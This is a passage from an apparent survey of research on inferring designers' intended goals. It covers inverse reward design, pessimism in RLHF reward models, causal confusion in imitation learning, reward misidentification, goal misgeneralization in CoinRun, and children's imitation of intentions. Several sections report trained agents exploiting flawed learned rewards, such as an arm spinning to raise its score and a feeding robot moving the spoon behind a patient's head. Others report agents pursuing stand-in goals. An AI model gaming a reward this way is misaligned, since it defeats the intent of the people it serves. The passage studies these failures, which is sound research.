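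The other way was to train a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and then score the labels. Every method did much worse with this proxy. The classifier had to give lava one of these three labels, and a single cell labelled as target is enough to attract a robot. If the classifier labelled five lava cells at random, there would be an 87% chance that it labelled at least one as target.

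The IRD robot had a further difficulty because it considers only rewards that are weighted sums of the 50 numbers, while a classifier's labels change abruptly from one terrain to another. The robot had to find a weighted sum that reproduced the behaviour and work out how uncertain to be about it. Finding one that fitted was much easier when the proxy was itself a weighted sum.

The researchers chose all the proxies themselves, so the experiments test the inference and the planning but not the assumption about how people write rewards.

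### Excessive caution and wrong assumptions

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 1, and the robot can reach the target directly in 4 steps or take 2 extra steps to collect what looks like a pot of gold. There is a 90% chance that Alice would value the gold at 10 and a 10% chance that she wouldn't value it at all. The expected reward is 3 with the gold and −4 without it. But in the worst case the gold is worthless and collecting it gives a reward of −6, so the robot takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases.

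IRD restricts the robot less than a rule against everything unfamiliar would, because it can learn which differences don't matter. Suppose the training maps had light and dark grass, and Alice's proxy sent the robot across both even where avoiding one was easy. This would be evidence that she doesn't care about the shade.

The inference can also fail because the true reward is not among the candidates. Suppose the robot sees only the brightness of each cell, and grass is dark, dirt is medium and lava is bright. A reward that is a fixed multiple of brightness can penalise grass or lava relative to dirt, but not both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar problem with encoding terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. Allowing more complicated rewards would help, but more rewards would then fit the training behaviour, so a worst-case planner would have to guard against more of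 them. Planning, already the main bottleneck, would also take longer.

The model of the designer may also be wrong. It assumes that Alice's errors are random and that serious ones are rare. If she judges every test from an overhead video that doesn't show scratches on the furniture, she will keep approving rewards that let the robot scratch it. A robot using this model will conclude that she doesn't mind the scratches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan to allow for systematic errors, but somebody would have to tell the robot what those errors are, just as somebody has to supply a normative assumption when a robot learns from behaviour.

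The robot also has to know which rewards Alice could have written. If every proxy she knew how to write sent the robot around the grass, her choice would not be evidence that she wants the grass avoided. *Introduction to Choice Set Misspecification in Reward* describes experiments on mistakes about which options the human had, using a 20-by-20 grid with varying amounts of lava. In some cases, the best option is available to the robot but was not available to the human.

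### A separate reward for each environment

Writing one reward that works everywhere is tedious, because a change that improves the robot's behaviour in one environment may ruin it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The robot treats each one as independent evidence about a single true reward and multiplies the probabilities. In the grass example, one map multiplied the odds that Alice minds the grass by 7.4. A second, similar map with its own proxy would bring the combined factor to about 55.

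They tested this on people recruited online. Thirty designed rewards for a grid world, and 60 designed them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a vase and a person. Participants adjusted sliders until the robot followed a route they had seen. On average across the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than designing a single one and led to 69.8% lower regret in new environments. Participants also found this easier. In the grid world, they gave it an average ease rating of 5.49, compared with 2.35 for designing a single reward.

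The study also provides some evidence for IRD itself. The robot did better in the new grid worlds when the researchers treated the single reward as evidence instead of taking it literally, though not as well as it did with separate rewards. The robot used the average of the candidate rewards, so the study doesn't test risk-averse planning. Participants were also copying a route, which is easier than deciding what they want.

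In further experiments, the separate method had a clear advantage when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With only two kinds per map, the designer's task was easy either way, and with all five, separate rewards were about as hard to write as a single one. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. When few rewards produced the right route on a map, designing for that map took longer but led to better rewards, because it ruled out more alternatives.

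### Letting the robot choose the next test

A designer who forgot about lava is unlikely to choose an environment that contains it. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes the environments instead. After the designer writes each proxy reward, the robot searches a large collection of possible environments for the one where the designer's next reward should most reduce its uncertainty about the intended reward. The designer then revises the reward to work there.

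In the lava example, the robot would learn nothing about lava from another map of grass and dirt, so it would propose the map with the 4-step crossing and the 6-step detour. Suppose Alice again has one proxy for each route, β is 1, and she writes the one that leads to the detour. The probability that lava has a weight of −10 then rises from 10% to about 48%. The expected value of crossing falls to about −8.8, so even a robot that maximises expected reward now takes the detour.

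He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among other cars and obstacles. Fourteen robotics experts from their own university designed rewards over four rounds. Rewards written for environments the robot proposed led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards written for random environments or the most crowded ones. The crowded environments tended to repeat problems the designers had already fixed. The robot's proposals included some fairly empty roads where the car behaved badly, and others where it narrowly avoided a crash without breaking any of the seven scoring rules.

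The method can propose only environments from its collection. He and Dragan point out that if deployment is drastically different from those environments, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated. For example, a simulator without lava would never produce the map Alice needs to see.

### Preferences that are already visible in a room

People also leave evidence of their preferences in the places where they live. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, consider a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Its written reward doesn't mention the vase, but Alice has been using the room and the vase is still intact. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have a one in ten chance of breaking it on each crossing, and someone who cared would never break it. After 30 crossings, an intact vase raises the odds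 that Alice cares by a factor of about 24.

Their algorithm finds the reward that best explains the current state of the room, given what Alice might have done before the robot arrived. It then adds this reward to the written one. In a simulated room, the robot walked around the vase. In another simulation, the robot received no task, but it began to harvest apples after seeing two in a basket near some apple trees.

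Simpler safeguards did worse in some of these tests. A robot penalized for any change to its surroundings immediately broke a toy train to stop it from moving. In a different test, the train needed a new battery to keep running, which the task didn't mention. The robot that had learned from the state of the room delivered the battery, but robots with general penalties for side effects did not, because using up a battery is itself a side effect.

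The algorithm failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its condition was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it. Robots with general penalties for side effects avoided the vase. The algorithm also needs to know how the world works, since an object may be in its current state for reasons unrelated to Alice. In these tests, the researchers supplied this knowledge, along with a list of the features that might matter.

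### What the designer expected to happen

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) infer what users expected of the robot rather than a true reward. In their view, users expect the robot to reach some states and avoid others, and write a reward they believe will make it do so. The reward may fail because one of those beliefs is wrong. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the user has mixed them up. They prove that in such cases there may be no reward that is right in both the user's picture of the world and the real world, and conclude that this rules out methods such as IRD.

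This conclusion is too strong. In the example, the formal model attaches rewards to actions and the robot can't act after pressing a switch, so the user can reward only the pressing of a particular switch. IRD attaches rewards to states instead. If the user rewards being in the safe state, a robot that knows how the switches work will press the right one, even though the user would have pressed the other. The criticism does show that IRD needs knowledge of the environment as the designer imagined it, including any mistakes.

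Their own method also assumes that the robot knows the user's beliefs. The robot first works out what the written reward would lead to if those beliefs were true. The user might want to avoid any state that no optimal policy would visit, and to reach any state that every optimal policy would visit. The robot then looks for a plan that meets all these possible expectations in the real environment, and asks the user about particular states if there isn't one. The final plan is guaranteed to meet all of the user's expectations. In tests on five kinds of grid world, the average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.3.

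A simplified version of IRD failed to meet between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average in the same worlds. This version skipped the inference over possible rewards and couldn't ask questions, so the comparison is weak evidence against the full method. The answers to the questions also came from the correct solution, whereas real users might have answered some wrongly.

### Pessimism in language model training

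Developers often train language models with a learned reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The reward model is most accurate on answers like those in its training data, much as Alice's reward is most reliable on terrain like her training maps. Several recent papers use the same kind of pessimism as IRD, but they estimate the uncertainty without modeling what a designer intended.

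*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) deals with systems that generate many answers and choose the highest-scoring one. It estimates the reward model's uncertainty about each answer and subtracts a multiple of it from the score. If one answer scores 9 with an uncertainty of 4, and another scores 8 with an uncertainty of 1, subtracting the full uncertainty leaves 5 and 7, so the system picks the second answer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty for answers whose internal features are unusual compared with those the model produced before reinforcement learning. A feature that hardly varied then but takes an extreme value now is unfamiliar in the same way as lava on a new map.

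Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that covers the range from average-case to worst-case planning. If *r* is the uncertain reward, the cautious value of an option is

−τ × ln(average of e^(−*r*/τ))

This formula approaches the ordinary average when τ is very large and the worst case when τ is close to zero. Hahami and colleagues show that several existing rules for combining reward models are limits or approximations of it.

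The formula also suggests a way to make Alice's robot less cautious. With τ at 5, crossing the lava is worth about −6.5 and the detour is worth −6, so the robot takes the detour. Fetching the gold is worth about 1.5 and leaving it is worth −4, so the robot now collects the gold. Someone still has to choose τ, and at 10 the robot would cross the lava.

*RDA* (2026) describes an agent that automates the designer's role. It takes an instruction, such as a text or a video, and searches for a reward function that produces matching behaviour. The resulting reward is still a proxy, tested only in the environments available during the search, so a robot could treat it as evidence, just as it would a reward from Alice.

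### Can a reward fixed in advance contain enough information?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, challenge the practice of fixing a reward before the agent starts to learn about its environment. They prove a lower limit on how much information about the true reward the designer must supply if a very capable agent is to be safe:

information needed ≥ *D* ÷ *a*

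Here *a* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, of the agent bringing about any one outcome. *D* measures the gap between safe performance and what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward. Suppose the best outcome scores 1, safe performance means scoring at least 0.5, and maximising an arbitrary reward reliably scores 0.01. *D* is then about 2.3 bits, and if *a* is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits.

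That would fit in less than a megabyte, but Marklund and colleagues think the real figures are far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes. The agent may be unable to reach that outcome, so a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of alternatives.

The argument also applies to a robot that infers the possible rewards once and never updates them, although the paper doesn't discuss IRD. Averaging those rewards, or using the lowest one for each outcome, produces another fixed reward. The inference makes better use of what Alice wrote, but it can't add information that neither she nor the prior supplied.

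However, the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extension allows groups of outcomes to have the same value, but it still treats the groups as unrelated. People's values are much more connected than that. Someone who learns that Alice doesn't want her robot to melt can guess that she doesn't want it to be crushed either.

In the extended version, the limit also falls to *D* if the agent can always reach some recognisable group of outcomes with the same value, such as those where it stays put and the world carries on as before. A cautious IRD robot relies on having a safe option like this, although taking it accomplishes little.

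Marklund and colleagues discuss two remedies. Developers could limit how strongly the agent optimises. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about what people want allows for a proxy with which a suitably limited agent does better than an agent with no such information. Developers could also let the agent keep learning what people want after deployment, through feedback, questions and evidence in its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues leave to future research how far this continued learning can prevent catastrophic outcomes.

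## Experiments with simulated robots and game agents

Researchers can use simulated robots and game agents to find out which goals learners pick up in practice, because they write the true reward themselves. They can measure how far a trained system falls short of that reward, and can move a coin or hide a dashboard light to see whether the system's behaviour changes.

### Copying a driver who brakes

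The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, in which a network learns to predict the expert's action from camera or sensor data, without inferring a reward. The network may suffer from *causal confusion*, which means relying on something that correlates with the right action instead of whatever in the world led the expert to take it, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019).

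In one example, two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because it has learned to brake for pedestrians, whereas the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

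Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments, and the driver brakes ten times, for ten moments each. In the picture, the brake light comes on one moment after she presses the pedal and goes off one moment after she releases it. A copy that brakes whenever the light is on makes two mistakes per stop, so it matches her 98% of the time. A copy that watches for pedestrians but misjudges 3% of moments matches her 97% of the time, so more recordings of the same driver would favour the first copy. But when the first copy drives, the light comes on only if it brakes, and it brakes only if the light is on, so it never brakes.

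Extra information made the copy worse because the dashboard shows what the driver was already doing. People who are braking usually keep braking for a while, so the last action predicts the next one very well. In the recordings, the driver's own judgement keeps that prediction reliable. Once the copy takes over, the past actions are its own and no longer carry any information about pedestrians.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and the video game Pong. In one version of each task, the learner could also see the expert's previous action, which appeared in the video games as a small number on the screen. All the learners predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. But the learners that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In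 Pong, the learner that could see the number made better predictions but got a lower score.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the researchers planted the misleading feature in these tasks. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a realistic driving simulator, where nobody planted such a feature. Wang and colleagues had trained one network with a record of the car's recent path and one without. The network with the record predicted held-out driving better, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied a lot.

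### Switching the light on by hand

Someone could expose the error by switching on the brake light without touching the brake. The two situations have very different probabilities:

P(driver brakes, given that the light is on) ≈ 1

P(driver brakes, given that somebody has switched the light on) = P(driver brakes)

In the recording above, the second probability is only 10%. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) suggests that a copy should learn this second kind of probability, which describes what the expert would do if somebody put her in a given situation. Ordinary recordings don't contain these probabilities, so the learner has to experiment or ask.

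De Haan and colleagues tested a way to find which features cause an expert's actions. With three features, such as the pedestrian, the traffic light and the brake light, there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of causes. The researchers trained one network while hiding randomly chosen features, so that it could imitate the expert using any of these sets. They then ran the network in the environment with different sets and compared the total scores. A version that relied on the brake light would crash and score badly. On the two simplest tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of attempts.

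The alternative was to ask the expert what to do in the situations where the versions disagreed most. This resembles the ambiguity identification that Soares hoped for, but adds a measure of which questions are worth asking. An empty road with the brake light on would be a good situation to ask about, because a version that uses the light would brake and the expert would not. On the hopping robot, this approach took fewer questions than an older method, which needed tens of thousands to reach similar scores. It didn't work on the video games, possibly because agreeing with the expert doesn't always lead to a high score.

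Running the versions worked better overall, but it used the game's score, which gave information about the intended goal that the demonstrations lacked. Someone who turned to demonstrations because they couldn't write down a reward might have no such score. Both methods also work best when each input describes one feature. When the researchers mixed the inputs of one task, the average score on that task after 20 questions fell from −140 to −165.

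*GABRIL* (2025) also trains the imitating agent with recordings of where the demonstrator was looking. If a driver was looking at a pedestrian when she braked, the dashboard light is a less plausible reason for braking. Demonstrators provide this evidence without any extra effort.

### Robots that follow the camera

Causal confusion is still a problem for robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a "standing hazard of imitation learning" and lists several known forms. A driving network that is given the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and a network that is given its own history may learn to repeat its last action. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot systems use only the current observation, because adding earlier ones often makes them perform worse. This avoids the shortcut but discards information that would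 sometimes be useful.

Researchers disagree about whether the copy fails because it learned the wrong cause or because it had no examples of what to do. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites work that rejects causal confusion as the explanation and attributes the failure to feedback-driven distribution shift, in which the copy's own actions lead it into situations the expert never met. In both explanations, the copy's own actions create the situations where it fails.

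An experiment on a real robot arm gives strong evidence that, in at least one case, a robot learned the wrong cause for the actions it was shown. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used π0, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and had already trained on large collections of robot recordings. They trained it further on demonstrations of one task from camera position A and a different task from camera position B. When they then used position A and gave the instruction for the second task, the robot often performed the first task. It had linked the action to the camera position and was ignoring the instruction.

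The researchers then added demonstrations of a third task, filmed from both positions. These included neither of the swapped combinations, but the robot's success rate on those combinations rose from 20% to 75%, and a human-assessed score for following the camera fell from 0.6 to 0. A rule such as "do the third task if asked, and otherwise follow the camera" would still have fitted all the demonstrations, but the robot did not learn it. Once the camera position no longer determined the action, following instructions was apparently easier to learn than a rule with an exception. Generating artificial images of each task from the other camera position raised the success rate to 55%.

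Xing and colleagues give a formula for how strongly such a shortcut links tasks to camera positions. Suppose two equally large sets of demonstrations share no tasks and no positions, and that within each set the two vary independently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between task and position is

4 ÷ (*C* + 4)

Here *C* is the total variety within the sets, measured in bits. With one task and one position in each set, *C* is 0 and the link is 1, so the position reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common positions in each set, each of the four lists contributes 2 bits, so *C* is 8 and the link is about 0.33.

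Variety can also make things worse if it isn't independent of the task. In a simulation, the researchers increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. The success rate on new combinations of task and position fell to zero because each position identified a single task. This may help explain why very large collections of robot recordings don't solve the problem. The best-known collection has over a million recordings but consists of many separate sets from different laboratories, so the background often reveals the task. Three systems trained on it picked up a can of cola when Xing and colleagues asked them to put a spoon on a towel. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes sensitivity to irrelevant parts of the picture as still unresolved in robot systems of this kind.

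### Rewards learned from comparisons

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a learner that infers a reward is less vulnerable than one that copies actions. It might be, because a reward learner tries to find out what makes an attempt good. The researchers recorded 324 attempts at each task, ranging from expert to completely random. Comparing every pair of attempts gave 324 × 323 ÷ 2 = 52,326 preference labels. The labels came from the task's true reward, so they contained no human errors.

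A network learned a reward from these labels using the same odds rule as Jeon and colleagues. A simulated robot then trained to maximise the learned reward, and a second robot trained on the true reward for comparison.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move the tip of an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
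| Feeding: bring food to a patient's mouth | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching: scratch a spot on a patient's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the robot trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the robot trained on the true reward, so it had not simply failed to learn. For Reacher, the totals were about 45 and 3. The arm got its high total by folding up and spinning as fast as it could.

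The feeding robot shows how a reward can rank ordinary attempts correctly and still be wrong. Suppose a sensor reports how many centimetres the spoon is in front of the mouth. Almost all the recorded attempts stayed in front of the face, where a smaller number means a shorter distance, so "make the number smaller" and "get closer to the mouth" agree on nearly every comparison. But the number becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, and the wrong reward rates −30, which is 30 cm behind the mouth, as better than 0. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it. A recording of a spoon behind the head would have distinguished the two goals, but hardly any attempts went there.

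The spinning arm had a different cause. In the recordings, joint speed was very weakly correlated with good attempts, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. If, for example, that weight is 0.01 and the recorded speeds never exceed 5, speed adds at most 0.05 to the reward, which rarely changes which of two attempts looks better. But a robot that reaches a speed of 1,000 gains 10. The error had little effect on the test comparisons, but training the robot to increase its reward pushed it towards the speeds at which the error was largest.

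### Distractions, noise and hidden causes

Speed is a *distractor*, a feature that plays no part in the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors from Reacher, its performance improved drastically, and the more of them they left in, the worse it did. Removing distractors didn't help the feeding robot, because the spoon's position does affect the true reward and the network had learned the wrong relationship between the two. A person could not have corrected that mistake by specifying which features were relevant.

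Errors in the labels also did a surprising amount of harm. The researchers simulated people who made random mistakes, gave too little weight to the early part of an attempt, or skipped comparisons between two poor attempts. Test accuracy stayed high, but the robots performed much worse. In one comparison, the simulated person chose at random more often when two attempts were close. This person mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs, yet collecting more of their labels appeared to make the robot worse. An ideal reasoner would have averaged out such errors, as with the desk photographs, but a network may use irrelevant features to explain them. That would fit another result, in which noise and distractors together greatly reduced performance.

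The reward network did worst when its input left out something that the labels depended on. In a separate version of the feeding task, it received no information about the food. The robot trained on its reward brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 97.3% when the network had the information. A robot that had no information about the food itself still succeeded in 99.0% of attempts when trained on the true reward. The reward network needed the information to learn what the labels meant, because without it a neat delivery and a delivery with an empty spoon could look the same. The network instead fit their different labels using details such as the angle of a joint.

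Scratching was hard to learn even when the network's inputs included everything relevant. A scratch requires the tool to touch the right place, move along the skin and not press too hard, so no single measurement shows whether one has happened. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. Providing that input required someone to define a scratch, which is part of the work that learning from comparisons is meant to save.

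More labels helped in some tasks. The feeding robot's success rate rose from 5.7% with 780 labels to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with all 52,326. Success on the scratching task barely improved. In a running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly correct with the two larger sets of labels. This suggests the problem is less severe when one visible feature accounts for most of the reward.

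Tien and colleagues also had the robot produce new attempts, labelled them and retrained, repeating this cycle 50 times. The robot still performed poorly, although the test was only preliminary. More cycles might have been expected to help, because the new attempts would include the behaviour that the learned reward overrated, and so provide the missing examples that separate the intended goal from the learned one.

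Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, got somewhat better results by choosing which recordings to compare. In some of their tasks, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent walks and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a good sign of success, but the agent can make the water settle by stopping anywhere. Their method keeps a ranked list of recordings and adds whichever one should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. It had the highest average score on five of six tasks, mainly because the agent learned the wrong goal in fewer runs. Each task had only five runs, and they describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

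### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when a designer writes the correct reward, rather than having it learned. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

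The reward was correct throughout, so the agent could not have learned from a wrong label. The training levels had the goal-environment ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues formalised, because running to the end and getting the coin required the same moves.

Identifying the agent's goal from its behaviour takes some care, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive, so its success rate doesn't necessarily show how often it was pursuing the coin.

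The coin was always next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to get the coin or run to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going in all 114 cases. However, the part of the same network that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions just before the wall, and they hardly changed when the coin was missing. The part that chose the moves and the part that predicted the reward had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin, so inferring the agent's goal from its reward predictions would have given a wrong account of what it did.

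The agent was far more likely to go for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. That share of separating examples is within the 1% to 10% range that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found sufficient in their three tasks. The examples also didn't have to cover every possible coin position. In another replication, described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

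Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests, using up one key per chest. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so the agent could do well by collecting every key it saw. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent treated collecting keys as a goal in itself, going out of its way to get them all before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. The researchers suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

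### Colour, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent follows colour or shape when both fit its training equally well. They trained it to find a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, which seems to show that it followed colour more than shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) traced much of this preference to how the agent sees. They found that shrinking the picture for the agent made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. They corrected this and trained more than 1,000 agents in simpler mazes. The agents still usually preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

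The explanation is that a computer stores each picture as separate red, green and blue layers, and a yellow object is bright in both the red and the green. An agent can therefore find the yellow line using either layer. An agent that uses only the red layer can barely see a green line, so it goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour over shape. An agent that uses the green layer can see both objects and tends to choose the line.

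Nothing in the task favours one layer over the other. Agents trained the same way developed different preferences when only the random numbers that set their starting weights and training mazes differed. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Testing a few agents may therefore miss behaviour that another run of the same training method would produce.

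### Forecasting a goal from the training history

Outcomes are still predictable on average, even though luck affects them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents in small random mazes to see how training history shapes the goals that agents pursue. Each agent learned to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many were then trained in a second stage to find a different object, and some mazes also contained a decoy that earned no reward. Afterwards, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

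The researchers first tested whether the agents had consistent preferences, since training had never required a choice between unfamiliar objects. For each agent, they scored every object using three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict the agent's favourite in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near ties. An agent that preferred crosses to rings and rings to diamonds would therefore usually prefer crosses to diamonds. Predicting an agent's choices from its training is harder than predicting them from its other choices, as the researchers did here.

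Shape usually attracted the agents more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found. Crosses attracted them most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least. But an agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things. Even within these mazes, then, the agents' choices depended on how easily the network could pick out each particular feature, not simply on whether it was a shape or a colour.

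Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

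Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which each feature has a value and an object is worth the sum of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, and features that are easier for the network to pick out get a larger share of the increase. Suppose the level is 2, shapes are three times as easy to pick out as colours, and all values start at 0. The values then come out as follows:

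| Training | Cross | Diamond | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond only | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.875 |

In the last row, the red diamond already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training only has to add 1.5, and three quarters of that (1.125) goes to the diamond shape. The cross keeps its full value because nothing in the second-stage mazes lowers it. When this agent chooses between a blue cross and a blue diamond, the model gives odds of e^(1.5 − 1.125), or about 1.5 to 1, in favour of the cross, even though the agent trained on diamonds more recently.

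The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 adjustable parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Given only an agent's training history, it correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when the researchers left out the mazes where the agent reached neither object. A version given only the most recent goal was right in 77.3% and 71.7% of pairs, respectively. These percentages come from the data used to fit the model, but its average error was only slightly larger for training histories left out of the fitting. When the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages much better than chance.

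The order of the two stages mattered less than their content. A version of the model that ignored the order did almost as well. However, when the goals shared a feature, reversing the stages sometimes changed an agent's preferences greatly.

Brown and Young used one kind of network and one kind of maze, and trained only one agent per training history. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that chance alone can change which feature an agent follows, some of the differences between histories may also be due to chance. The strengths the model assigns to crosses or red would probably not carry over to another network. The more useful result is that researchers can measure such strengths in simple cases and use them to predict what happens in more complicated ones.

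### Learners that start with more knowledge

Most of the networks in these experiments began with random weights and had no data about coins, patients or drivers from outside the task. They therefore had no way to learn that people collect coins and don't usually care about the right-hand side of a screen. Training on human writing would provide this information, which might steer a system towards the coin.

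The experiment with the robot arm that followed the camera comes closest here to testing this idea. Xing and colleagues started with a network that had already trained on many robot tasks and could take written instructions. It still learned the shortcut from two narrow sets of demonstrations, so earlier training doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid it. In their simulations, showing objects in more varied positions reduced the shortcut in the two systems that received instructions, but not in the one that used only images. The researchers suspect that the instructions helped the systems tell which parts of the picture mattered.

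People could give even that robot only the name of a task. They couldn't tell it why the task was worth doing, or ask which of two interpretations of the demonstrations it had adopted. To study either kind of exchange, researchers need learners that already understand something about people's reasons, such as children and language models.

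## How children infer what a demonstrator intended

Children often work out what an adult is trying to do after watching only a few attempts. To find out how, psychologists stage demonstrations in which the adult's movements don't match the adult's purpose, then watch whether the children copy the movements or carry out the purpose.

### Learning from failed attempts

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-old children an adult who failed three times with each of five toys, without any words or facial expressions to show that something had gone wrong. For example, he pulled at the ends of a dumbbell-shaped toy, but his hand slipped off each time. He also held a string of beads over a cylinder and let it fall outside. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

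Children who saw only his failed attempts did what he had been trying to do in 80% of trials, rather than copying his movements and dropping the beads on the table. Children who had seen him succeed did it about as often (76%). The rate was 24% for children who had seen no demonstration and 20% for those who had seen him handle the toys in other ways. Each group had only ten children, but the gap between the first two groups and the other two is large. The children who saw only failures had never seen the result he wanted, so they could not have been copying it.

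The movements alone might have suggested the intended result to the children, so Meltzoff tested 60 more children with the dumbbell. Half saw a person's hand slip off it, and half saw a machine's pincers slip off in the same way. The children watched both closely, but 60% pulled the dumbbell apart after watching the person and only 10% did after watching the machine. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age interpret people's actions, but not a machine's movements, in terms of goals. He left open whether they also attribute an intention to the person's mind.

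Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, tested the simpler explanation that a failed attempt shows children which parts of a toy go together, and that this may be all they need. Some 19-month-olds saw each toy only before and after an adult used it behind a screen. These children produced the intended result in 48% of trials, compared with 54% after the adult's failed attempts, 76% after his successful ones and 25% after he handled the toy in other ways. Children produced the result with their first action in 32% of trials after failed attempts and 60% after successful ones, so some may have discovered the intended result by exploring the toy.

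However, the children in the screen group had seen the finished result, unlike the children who watched failures. The screen group's 48% was also not significantly above the 25% for other handling, again with only ten children per group. Learning about the toy doesn't easily explain the machine result, because the dumbbell was the same in both cases. Children probably combine what they learn about objects with assumptions about people.

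### Why use your head if your hands are free?

Someone who understands a goal still has to decide which parts of a demonstration matter for reaching it. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, studied this with a lamp that lit up when touched. An adult switched it on with her forehead. In one condition, she had said she was cold and was holding a blanket around herself with both hands. In the other, the blanket lay over her shoulders and her hands were free.

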